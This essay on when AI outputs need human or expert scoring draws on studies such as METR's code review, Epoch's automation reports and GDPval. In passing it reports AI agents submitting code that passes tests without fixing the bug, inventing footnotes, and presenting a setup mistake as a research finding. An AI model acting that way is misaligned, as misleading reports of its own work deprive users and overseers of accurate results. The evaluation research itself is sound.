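Some rejections were for verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. But the maintainers also rejected changes that broke other parts of the software or did not fix the reported bug at all. These failures are more serious for anyone relying on the benchmark, because its tests are supposed to show that the bug is fixed.

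The opposite error, in which tests reject a good fix, seems to be rare in this benchmark. Maintainers read 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning about strict tests, because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests.

The study has several limitations, most of which METR points out. The agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. They may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, but this evidence mostly disappeared when METR considered only models that were the best available at their release. Models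 have improved a great deal since Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current ones.

Maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, so their judgement is not a perfect standard either. But it does measure whether the people responsible for the software would want the code, which the tests do not.

### Staff work at Epoch

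Much office work has no equivalent of software's tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to tidy, self-contained tasks. Its author, Anson Ho, instead gave AI agents three tasks that Epoch's staff, mostly Ho himself, had done, and decided he would not use the results. One agent copied an article into the newsletter platform Substack but made up the footnotes. Another wrote an article on which Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

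One person judged these tasks, which he knew well, and nobody tried to hide that an AI had done them. His opinion is a good guide to whether he would use the output, but another editor might have kept more of it.

In October 2026 Epoch published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

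Epoch scored the outputs with rubrics listing the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. No output reached 100%, the score that would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

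A model can meet 65% of the criteria on average and still not fully succeed at any task. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Even at 95% per criterion, it would fully succeed only 60% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, and Hong and colleagues note that the models may be meeting the easier ones. So an average of 65% does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job.

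The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A program could easily confirm that the experiment had run and that the report contained results, but only someone who understood experiments could see that the main result came from a mistake in the setup.

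In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but its chart was too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Comparing a chart to a stored answer wouldn't help much here, because charts can be good or bad in many different ways.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a sensible reason to drop a task, but if evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail, however much work the models have already taken over. The finding that every task was a fail therefore applies only to the tasks that were left, at one small research organisation.

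The result has held for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Other reasons to have people score

People need to read the AI's outputs on a new task because nobody yet knows how it will fail. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) advises developers to read the first outputs themselves when they start error analysis, which means noting what is wrong with each output and grouping the notes by type of failure. If users keep complaining about "lag", for example, a language model may group their complaints under general performance problems, and the developers may miss that slow responses are a recurring complaint. After reading 30 to 50 records of the system's work, developers can use a model to suggest groupings, as long as they check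 them.

Rare errors can justify human scoring if they are expensive enough. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains an error that costs $50,000, such as a dosing mistake that injures a patient. The expected loss is $50 per output. If having a person read an output costs $5, reading every output saves money as long as the reader catches more than one error in ten. If each error cost only $500, the expected loss would be 50 cents per output, and reading every output would cost more than it could save.

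Changing models is another reason to return to manual scoring, even if the old checks still run. In METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did. A team that had learned what to look for in one model's code would have looked for the wrong things in another's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so old tests may need replacing as well.

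New users can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't change. An answer about drug interactions that suits a pharmacist may be dangerous for a patient who doesn't know which of its warnings are urgent. The same text now has to meet a different standard, and the old scores don't show whether it does.

Finally, people need to score any gold set used to test an automated grader. The hamel.dev guide recommends checking every label in such a set by hand, since labels from a language model would cause the same problem as raters who secretly use AI.

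### When manual scoring wastes effort

Human scoring adds little when an automated check covers everything that matters, as a database lookup can for a simple flight booking. It is still worth reading a few outputs at the start to make sure the lookup checks the right thing.

Having experts read outputs that a program can confidently reject also wastes their time. METR's five models each produced one change for each of 95 issues, 475 in total. The maintainers read all 265 that had passed the tests, but only 31 of the 210 that had failed. That sample was enough to suggest that the tests seldom rejected good work, and the maintainers didn't have to read the other 179.

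More scores are useful only if they could change what someone does. Once Ho had seen that an agent was inventing footnotes, scoring another hundred articles would have given a more precise failure rate but no better reason to reject the agent. Fixing the problem would be a better use of the time. More scores are also not useful when two versions of a product differ so much in price or speed that the developer will choose the same one whatever the raters think.

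Scores can also be worthless when the raters cannot tell good work from bad, because they have too little time or the work is beyond their ability. Adding more raters of the same kind then mostly adds expense.

### A decision procedure

These considerations can be put in order:

1. List what would make the output acceptable to the person who will use it, including faults that would lead a professional to reject it.
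2. For each item on the list, look for an exact answer, a test, a proof checker or a reference that could settle it. Leave the rest to a reader.
3. Run the mechanical checks first. Have a qualified person read some outputs that passed and a few that failed, and see how often they disagree with the checks.
4. For whatever still needs a reader, compare the cost of reading with the cost of the errors it would catch, and ask whether the scores could change a decision.
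5. Start again at the first step when the model, the users or the task changes.

Markdown is a simple format for writing text, and a published specification, CommonMark, defines how any Markdown input should be converted into a web page. One of MirrorCode's tasks is to rebuild an existing converter that follows CommonMark. Tests can compare the new program's output with the original's on thousands of inputs. If people will only run the program, somebody should check that the tests cover the specification, but there is little reason to score anything by hand. But if a team of programmers will have to maintain the code, the list in step 1 should include code they can understand and modify. METR's results suggest that passing the tests is poor evidence of that, so one of the programmers should read the code.

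Anna's tax question, by contrast, needs a human scorer. A program can check whether the agent's letter reaches the right conclusion about the two sale dates and gets the $250,000 limit right, but a tax professional has to judge whether it warns her about everything that could go wrong. The stakes justify paying for one, since the tax on $250,000 at a rate of 15% is $37,500. A professional should therefore read every letter, at least at first. After noticing the missing deadline, the professional can add it to the list so that an automated grader can look for it in later letters to people selling their homes, though the grader would still miss omissions that nobody has listed.

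## When must the scorer be a subject-matter expert, and how do experts score?

An output needs a subject-matter expert to score it when an ordinary reader can't see the faults that matter most. A lay rater would probably pass the letter about Anna's condo, because it is clear and reaches the right conclusion about both sale dates. Only someone who knows the tax rule would notice the missing deadline. Studies of translation, health advice and emotional support have tested how well lay raters detect such faults.

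### What lay raters miss

Machine translation has the longest record of comparing the two kinds of rater. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition, and in 2020 crowdworkers scored the entries for Chinese to English. They placed a professional's translation last of nine. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had new crowdworkers and professional translators score the same texts on a single scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). These are five of the ten translations they compared:

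| Translation | Crowdworkers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

Both groups identified the weakest system, but the crowdworkers ranked a machine first, while the professionals ranked both humans above every machine. Part of the difference may be noise, since each passage had three professional ratings and only one crowdworker rating.

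The results for English to German suggest another cause. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. Crowdworkers ranked their version fifth of ten, while professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

A separate group of professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error and recording its type and severity. Most major errors counted for 5 points and most minor ones for 1. Their ranking of the systems largely matched that of the other professionals. Most automatic metrics of the time agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's official human scores did. This comparison treats the professionals as the standard, so it can't prove them right. But MQM raters have to point to each error, so another translator can check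 whether it is there.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers as raters tested older, weaker translation systems. As systems improve, the remaining errors become subtler, and raters need more skill to find them.

According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), MQM and a simpler version called ESA are now the de facto gold standards at WMT. But scorers can still apply these methods carelessly. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two groups rescore English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition without time pressure. In-house evaluators with advanced English but not necessarily any translation experience used ESA, as WMT had, and 13 professional translators used a more detailed protocol.

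| Raters | Median time per passage | Average errors found per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the protocol. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the in-house evaluators found more errors than WMT's raters mainly because they spent longer. Both groups found a little over one error per minute. But skilled raters may take longer because they see more to check, so the effects of skill and time are hard to separate.

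Professionals no longer rate human translation clearly above machine translation. The best machine translation had fewer error points than the human translation (8.21 against 9.38), although Popov and colleagues found that machines still lagged in fluency. Freitag's finding about machine quality is therefore out of date, at least for this language pair, but the difference between kinds of rater remains.

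Health advice shows a similar pattern. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists 25 questions each from their own field. Each question came with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The experts chose the better answer and explained why. Ten lay users per field and a model grader based on GPT-4 also chose.

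| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the grader | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the grader, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the grader | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users with the grader, told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The experts' explanations show what they looked for. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer about the ketogenic diet did not warn someone with diabetes of its dangers. The grader often overlooked such problems and tended to reward detail.

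Szymanski and colleagues suspect that lay users agree with the grader more because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but the figures compare each group with the grader, not experts with lay users. The figures are also coarse, since all the grader's percentages are multiples of 4, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, telling the grader to act as an expert made it agree with the experts on only one more question per field.

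Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared lay raters with experts directly. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and told it to act as a friend, as a therapist or as neither. Raters then looked for nine behaviours, which fall into three groups:

- Soothing comforts the user.
- Reframing offers another way to see the situation.
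- Endorsing mostly means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame.

Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme scored 60 replies. The lay raters were 94 American adults, with about three rating each reply, who used a simplified version of the same rubric. Both experts marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters caught it in only 18 of them. The lay raters rarely saw endorsement where both experts said there was none. The table gives agreement between pairs of lay raters as an intraclass correlation and all other agreement as weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

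| Who agreed with whom | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A single lay rater is nearly useless for detecting endorsement. It's less clear that a group would be, because the lay average was about as close to the expert average as the two experts were to each other. Averaging removes some random error, which helps the lay raters here and also makes the two model graders look better than they are. The experts agreed only weakly on endorsement, so their scores are a shaky standard. Still, both experts agreed on the 30 cases, and the lay majority missed 12 of them.

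The lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would have missed this difference. It is unclear whether the difference harms anyone, because agreement is sometimes what a wronged person needs, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how users felt afterwards.

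Lay raters can be too generous as well as inattentive. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathic communication. It suggests the crowdworkers may have given speakers credit for good intentions.

### What lay raters can judge

Readers are better judges than experts of how an answer affects them. A patient knows whether an answer was satisfying or its tone felt cold, while an expert can only predict this. The psychologists in Szymanski's study preferred short answers in plain language, and one worried that too much information might cause unnecessary anxiety in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder could say whether this informed guess is right.

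Lay raters also have to represent the intended reader. Chi's participants judged replies to somebody else's distress, and a paid stranger may not react as the person who wrote the post would. Even real users can misjudge clarity, since a patient may misread a warning and feel sure they understood it. Asking patients what they would do next tests their understanding better than asking whether the text was clear.

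It is often practical to divide the rubric between experts and non-experts. A pharmacist can check a leaflet for errors and omissions, and patients can judge its wording and tone. The two sets of scores should stay separate, because in an average a high score for tone could offset a wrong dose.

### GDPval, a benchmark scored by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on office work, is probably the most elaborate published example of expert scoring. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, editors and concierges, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them as a gold subset.

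Professionals based the tasks they wrote on their own work. Each professional needed at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. They also had to show a record of promotion and management responsibility, and pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks. Other people, including professionals from the same occupation, reviewed each task at least three times.

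In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to managing reservations for the club's guest lodging. The model receives notes on the procedure and screenshots, and has to produce a formatted PDF suitable for print. A professional also produces one.

To score the results, OpenAI recruited more experts from the same occupation. Each expert saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote a detailed justification. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a given task took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of having a professional do the task from scratch, which took about 404 minutes and cost $361.

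Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 9 comparisons per task and 1,980 across the gold subset for each model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Even with the labels hidden, the work contained clues to its source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in place because removing them would have meant changing the work. An expert's view of AI could therefore have influenced their scores, as may have happened with the Hannover doctors.

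The written justifications helped explain the results. GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of its formatting, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. Developers would not have known what to fix if they had seen only a win rate.

GDPval scores each comparison as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂:

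agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Suppose three experts compare two guides to lodging reservations, one written by the model and one by the concierge. Two experts prefer the model's guide and the third prefers the concierge's, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0. The first two experts gave the same score, so their agreement is 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. Each of them disagrees with the third, so the agreement for each of those pairs is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0. The average over the three pairs is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33%.

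Across the gold subset, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time by this measure. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%, since a tie is never more than half a point from any expert's score. Measured from 50%, the experts' margin is 20.8 points and the grader's is 15.7, about three quarters as large.

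A grader can also agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. In the example above, a grader that preferred the model's guide would agree with two of the three experts and score 67%, compared with the experts' own 33%. Krippendorff's alpha or weighted kappa would have corrected for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less suitable here because the scores have an order, but alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered scores.

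The grader agreed less with the experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. This is a serious weakness in a tool that OpenAI might use to compare its models with competitors'. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as models improve.

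OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. The automated grader could not use the internet, so it couldn't judge tasks such as finding and downloading music. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. Missing fonts could change how a document looked, and the grader handled sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper proxy for expert grading but still recommends human experts.

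Later reports have kept the basic measure. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* still describes experts comparing unlabelled work and justifying their choices in writing. It reports that the best model won or tied against the professionals about 74% of the time, up from 47.6% for the best model in the original paper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% wins or ties for that model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the measure in its own adaptation, GDPval-AA v2, which rates models in Elo points. In this rating system from chess, the gap between two scores expresses how likely one competitor is to beat the other. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so under the standard formula Astra would win about 44% of their contests. These scores rank models but don't show how they compare with a professional.

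Differences in tasks and scoring help explain how a model can have a win rate near 85% on GDPval when Epoch found that no model's output met its standard for employees. GDPval's instructions are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average. Epoch's experts judge output against a standard, while GDPval's choose the better of two documents, which doesn't establish whether either is good enough to use. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better than the work it had lost to.

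### One expert on a product team

A company improving a single product needs less than a working year of expert time. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a hamel.dev guide based on work with more than 30 companies, advises finding the one or two people whose judgement matters most for the product, such as a lawyer for a legal tool or the director of customer service for a support chatbot. It warns developers against taking the role themselves or giving it to a convenient substitute such as their boss.

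The expert reads each output, decides whether it achieved what the user needed, and writes a critique explaining the verdict. The guide rejects scales from 1 to 5 because people mean different things by a 3 or a 4, and it is unclear how to act on either score. Pass or fail has a similar problem, since someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. In the guide's own examples, one assistant passes after canceling a flight without asking for confirmation, and another fails because it tells a locked-out user to reset the password but offers no further help. A different expert might reverse both verdicts, but the critique lets a colleague see the reasoning and object to it.

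The software company Honeycomb used this method for an AI that turns plain-English questions into database queries. A user asked for the slowest trace (the record of one request as it passes through a computer system). The AI's query calculated the longest duration but did not group the results by trace, so it could not show which trace was slowest. The query would run without error and return a plausible number, but Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, knew the query language well enough to reject it.

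The health technology company Anterior has clinicians check an AI that reviews treatment requests for insurers. In Lovejoy (2025), *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert*, the company's head of clinical AI describes a request for keyhole knee surgery. The AI had to decide whether the patient's record documented at least six weeks of unsuccessful conservative therapy. Almost every word of that criterion needs interpretation. Medication counts as conservative therapy only in some contexts. "Unsuccessful" might mean no improvement or only partial improvement, and a note that physiotherapy began eight weeks ago doesn't show that it continued.

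Anterior's review screen puts the patient's record and the insurer's guidelines on the right, and the AI's decision and reasoning on the left. The clinician marks the decision correct or incorrect and, if it is incorrect, chooses a type of failure: misreading the record, faulty clinical reasoning or misinterpreting the rules. The clinician can then suggest the missing knowledge on the same screen, while the case is fresh in their mind. Engineers get a set of cases that share a type of failure and can test whether a change fixes it.

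Lovejoy says that F1, a performance measure that balances false alarms and misses, rose from 95.7% to 99.2% over eight weeks of this work with one customer. That is the company's own figure, and the talk gives no sample size. Lovejoy would ideally have an experienced specialist check complex clinical reasoning, while a junior clinician may be enough for simpler tasks, but it is essential that the reviewer has done the work that the AI is doing.

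For the assistant that wrote to Anna, a scoring session might go like this:

1. The team collects about 30 letters, covering different kinds of client and some awkward cases, such as a client who has left out an important date.
2. A tax professional sees each letter on one screen with the client's facts and the relevant rules.
3. The professional decides whether the letter could go to the client as it stands, and writes down why. "Incomplete" is too short. "Fail: both dates qualify, but the letter doesn't warn her that she loses the tax break after August 2027" tells an engineer what to fix.
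4. If the team is comparing two versions of the assistant, the same professional scores both, in random order and without labels.
5. The team fixes the obvious faults and prepares a new batch.

The hamel.dev guide advises starting with 30 outputs and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. Thirty is usually enough to find common faults. A random batch of 30 letters has a 79% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of letters, but only a 26% chance for a fault that affects 1%. Thirty letters also give a poor estimate of the failure rate. If 6 of them fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

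The expert also needs enough time. A few dozen short letters may fit into a day, but at GDPval's 109 minutes each, 30 outputs would take more than 54 hours. If the documents are long, the team has to score fewer of them or have the expert check only selected parts. For comparing systems, short extracts from many documents can work better than long extracts from a few. With the number of ratings fixed at 900, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate rankings by scoring only three consecutive sentences in each document and covering more documents.

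Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, report from their own experience that a system typically needs three to five rounds of review and correction to satisfy its experts. Early rounds tend to find basic problems, such as missing sources, and later ones deal with tone, caveats and unusual cases. The framework would give experts the final say over quality, so that engineers could not overrule them on questions about their field. Gren and Dobslaw also note that many experts have never managed a set of tests, and that the engineers who have done so often lack the knowledge to judge the outputs.

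### One expert or several?

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends a single "benevolent dictator" for most small and medium-sized companies. One person can settle questions quickly and apply one standard throughout. If a product seems to need five experts to judge a single interaction, the guide says, it may be trying to do too much. The guide makes an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures, and tells them to measure agreement with Cohen's kappa.

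If a tax professional charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each letter, scoring 30 letters costs $500 with one professional and $1,500 with three. If each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time and their errors are independent, one professional will get about three letters wrong, and a majority of three will get about one wrong. If the goal is to find out what is going wrong with the assistant, the extra $1,000 would probably be better spent on having one professional score another 60 letters.

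Experts can also be hard to find at any price. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) recruited 24 people to mark errors in translations from Japanese, and only two completed the task.

A larger risk with one expert is consistent bias, which scoring more outputs doesn't reduce. In Freitag's data, the most lenient of the six professionals who scored Chinese-to-English translations gave an average of 3.50 error points per passage, and the strictest gave 6.27. The averages of the best and worst machine systems were only 0.82 points apart. If the lenient rater had scored the worst system and the strict rater the best, the worst system would probably have ranked above the best.

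Differences in strictness between experts matter less when the same person scores everything. A strict expert is strict with both versions of a product, so the comparison between them can still be fair. One expert is therefore a reasonable choice for deciding whether this week's version is better than last week's. But one expert might pass 70% of outputs where another would pass 85% of the same outputs, so a single expert's pass rate is a poor basis for telling customers or regulators how often the product is right. OpenAI needed several experts per task because GDPval makes public claims about how models compare with whole professions.

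Relying on a single expert can also hide disagreement. Gren and Dobslaw found that reviewing AI outputs often revealed that senior experts at the same organisation interpreted its policies differently. If only one of them scores, the product will follow that person's interpretation, and nobody may notice this until a customer reaches an expert who disagrees. A single expert's scores can also be inconsistent. Carter at Honeycomb realised this about his own judgements of some unusual cases while reading a model grader's critiques.

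A cheap safeguard is to have a second expert score part of each batch without seeing the first expert's verdicts. Scoring ten of the 30 tax letters twice would add about $167. Ten letters are too few for a reliable kappa, but the team can pool several batches, and even one disagreement may reveal a rule that the two experts interpret differently. The second expert should preferably come from another office, since colleagues who trained together may overlook the same problems.

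## What does it mean when an expert sees that an output is wrong but cannot say why?

The professional who scored the tax letters could explain each verdict, but experts can't always do that. A doctor may read an AI-written letter, find no false statement, and still refuse to send it. Engineers can't do much with "something is off", but if they ignore it, they may miss a fault that only an expert would notice. Such a verdict has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

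### Four explanations

The expert may have noticed a real fault that the rubric doesn't cover and that they can't yet identify. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria before and after reading AI outputs. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them.

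The expert may instead be drawing on tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. An expert who has noticed a missing criterion can usually state it after some work, but when the knowledge is tacit, any rule the expert writes down will give some outputs a different verdict than the expert would.

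A third possibility is that the task or its context is underspecified, so nobody has decided what a good output would be. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked a model to list the well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets, but not to extract hashtags. One participant took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the hash sign. In their guide *AI Evals*, Shankar and the consultant Hamel Husain advise teams to define success more precisely if they struggle to choose between pass and fail. They add that many teams find their model ignoring preferences that nobody told it about, such as a wish for short replies.

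The output may also have nothing wrong with it, and the expert may be reacting to its style or to something unfamiliar. A doctor who recognises AI-written prose and dislikes it may sense a fault where there is none. Such a feature is a real fault only if it would make the output worse for the people who use it, as when code ignores a project's conventions and others have to maintain it.

| Explanation | Product | Rubric | Automation |
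|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Fix the fault | Add the criterion, with an example | A grader can look for the fault once someone has described it |
| Tacit knowledge | Keep an expert involved, and make the output easier to check | Keep the overall verdict and collect contrasting examples | Leave these cases to people for now |
| Underspecified task | Decide who the output is for and what it must do | Rewrite the rubric after that decision | A grader would only automate somebody's guess |
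| Style or unfamiliarity | Change nothing unless users share the reaction | Leave style out, or score it separately | A grader that learned the reaction would reject good outputs |

A team can sometimes rely less on tacit knowledge by changing the product. *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) argues that outputs that are hard for a team to check are often hard for users to check too. One company's tool turned a patient's records into a report, often fifty pages or more, for a workers' compensation claim. A doctor had to reread the records to trust the report. Husain advised the founder to have the tool first extract the relevant facts, link each to its page in the records, and point out contradictions, such as two examinations with opposite results. The doctor would resolve the contradictions before the tool assembled the report.

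A doctor who can't say why a fifty-page report feels wrong may easily reject one of its facts. But checking facts one by one doesn't help if the fault is in how they fit together, since a report can get every fact right and still draw a poor conclusion. Husain also offers design sketches here, but no measurements of whether experts judged the redesigned outputs better.

### A test that separates them

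A team can narrow down the explanation in four steps:

1. Compare the output with a good one. Show the expert an output they have accepted for a similar request. The contrast may help them name a missing criterion. If they now object to the accepted output as well, their standard may have changed, or the task may be unclear.
2. Edit the bad output until the objection disappears. Change one thing at a time, without telling the expert what has changed. If new wording with the same meaning is enough, the objection was probably to style. If the output needs different content, the rubric probably lacks a criterion. If the right edit depends on facts about the reader that nobody has supplied, the task is underspecified. If the expert can repair the output but no rule seems to describe the repairs, the knowledge may be tacit.
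3. Ask a second expert who has not seen the verdict. If they also reject the output, personal taste becomes a less likely explanation, although two experts can share a prejudice.
4. Rescore after a delay. Mix the output with others and wait until the expert has probably forgotten it. If the objection has gone, it may have come from unfamiliarity or a passing mood.

Editing the output is the most informative step because it shows what changes the verdict without relying on the expert's explanation. Rescoring a single output is much weaker evidence, since a coin toss would repeat a pass-or-fail verdict half the time. It is better to rescore several doubtful outputs together, because coin tosses would repeat five out of five verdicts only about 3% of the time.

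### An invented example

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI to draft letters to patients' family doctors. Dr Osei, an experienced family doctor, scores the drafts with a rubric covering accuracy, completeness and clarity. One letter says that the hospital has started a patient on ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, and that "a blood test should follow in two weeks" to check the patient's kidneys. The letter meets every criterion, but Dr Osei fails it and writes: "Not right. Too long?"

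The team first puts the letter beside one that Dr Osei passed the month before. Dr Osei says the older letter is shorter and "feels more finished", but can't be more specific.

Next, an engineer cuts the new letter by a third. Dr Osei still fails it, so length wasn't the problem. Moving the blood test to the first paragraph doesn't help either. After checking what the hospital intends, the engineer restores the original letter and changes one sentence to "Please arrange a blood test in two weeks". Dr Osei passes it. The team then takes two letters that Dr Osei had passed and deletes the words that say who should do what. Dr Osei fails both.

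A doctor from another practice reads the original letter among nine others, without knowing that anyone has objected to it. She also fails it, and asks, "Am I doing this test or are you?" Three weeks later, Dr Osei scores the original and edited versions again, mixed in with new letters, and gives the same verdicts.

These results suggest that the criteria lacked a requirement to name who is responsible for each follow-up. The original letter met the old criterion for completeness because it mentioned the test. If shortening the letter had been enough to fix it, the objection would probably have been to style. If the hospital had never decided who arranges these tests, no edit could have fixed the letter until the hospital made that decision. If Dr Osei had kept repairing letters in ways that no rule could describe, the most likely explanation would have been tacit knowledge.

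### From free notes to counted failures

Running all four steps on every doubtful output would take too long. Error analysis finds the common faults faster, and the expert doesn't have to explain them fully at first. Husain and Shankar adapted its two stages, note-taking and grouping, from social research.

In the version *AI Evals* describes, the expert reads each record and writes down whatever makes the product less useful to the user, including problems the model didn't cause. If a support assistant says an order has shipped but has no way to provide a tracking link, the expert should still note the missing link. Husain and Shankar advise against looking for causes at this stage, because it slows the reading. In a long record, the expert can stop at the first failure, since an early error often causes later ones. Suggestions from a language model should come later, because they could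 influence what the expert notices.

The team then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the outputs in it. For the invented hospital, the result might look like this:

| Examples of free notes | Type of failure | Letters, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who does the test?" "Me or the hospital?" | Follow-up with nobody responsible | 9 |
| "Is she still taking the old tablets?" | Unclear change of medication | 5 |
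| "Found the request on page 2" | Request in the wrong place | 3 |
| "Don't like this one" | Unexplained | 2 |

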